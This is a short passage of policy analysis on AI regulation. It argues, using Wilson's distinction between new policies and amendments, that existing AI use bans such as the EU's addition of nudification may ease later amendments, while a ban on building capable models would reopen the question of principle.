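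Campaigners can fairly object that companies are the wrong test, because the claim that existing bans make later ones easier is mainly about legislators. People can also rely on a precedent without mentioning it. A parliament that has already banned some AI uses might respond to the next disaster with another ban, where a different parliament would ask for a report. The events of 2026 cannot rule this out, since most of the restraint was voluntary.

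Wilson's distinction between new policies and amendments helps show what a use ban might influence. Governments adopt important new policies after "dramatic or critical events", under unusual leadership, or when ideas have built up over time in the media. Amendments are easier when the original decision has settled the question of principle. Once the EU had accepted that it could prohibit AI practices, it could add nudification to the list within months of a scandal. A capability ban would reopen the question of principle, because legislators would have to decide whether the state may forbid a company to build a model at all.
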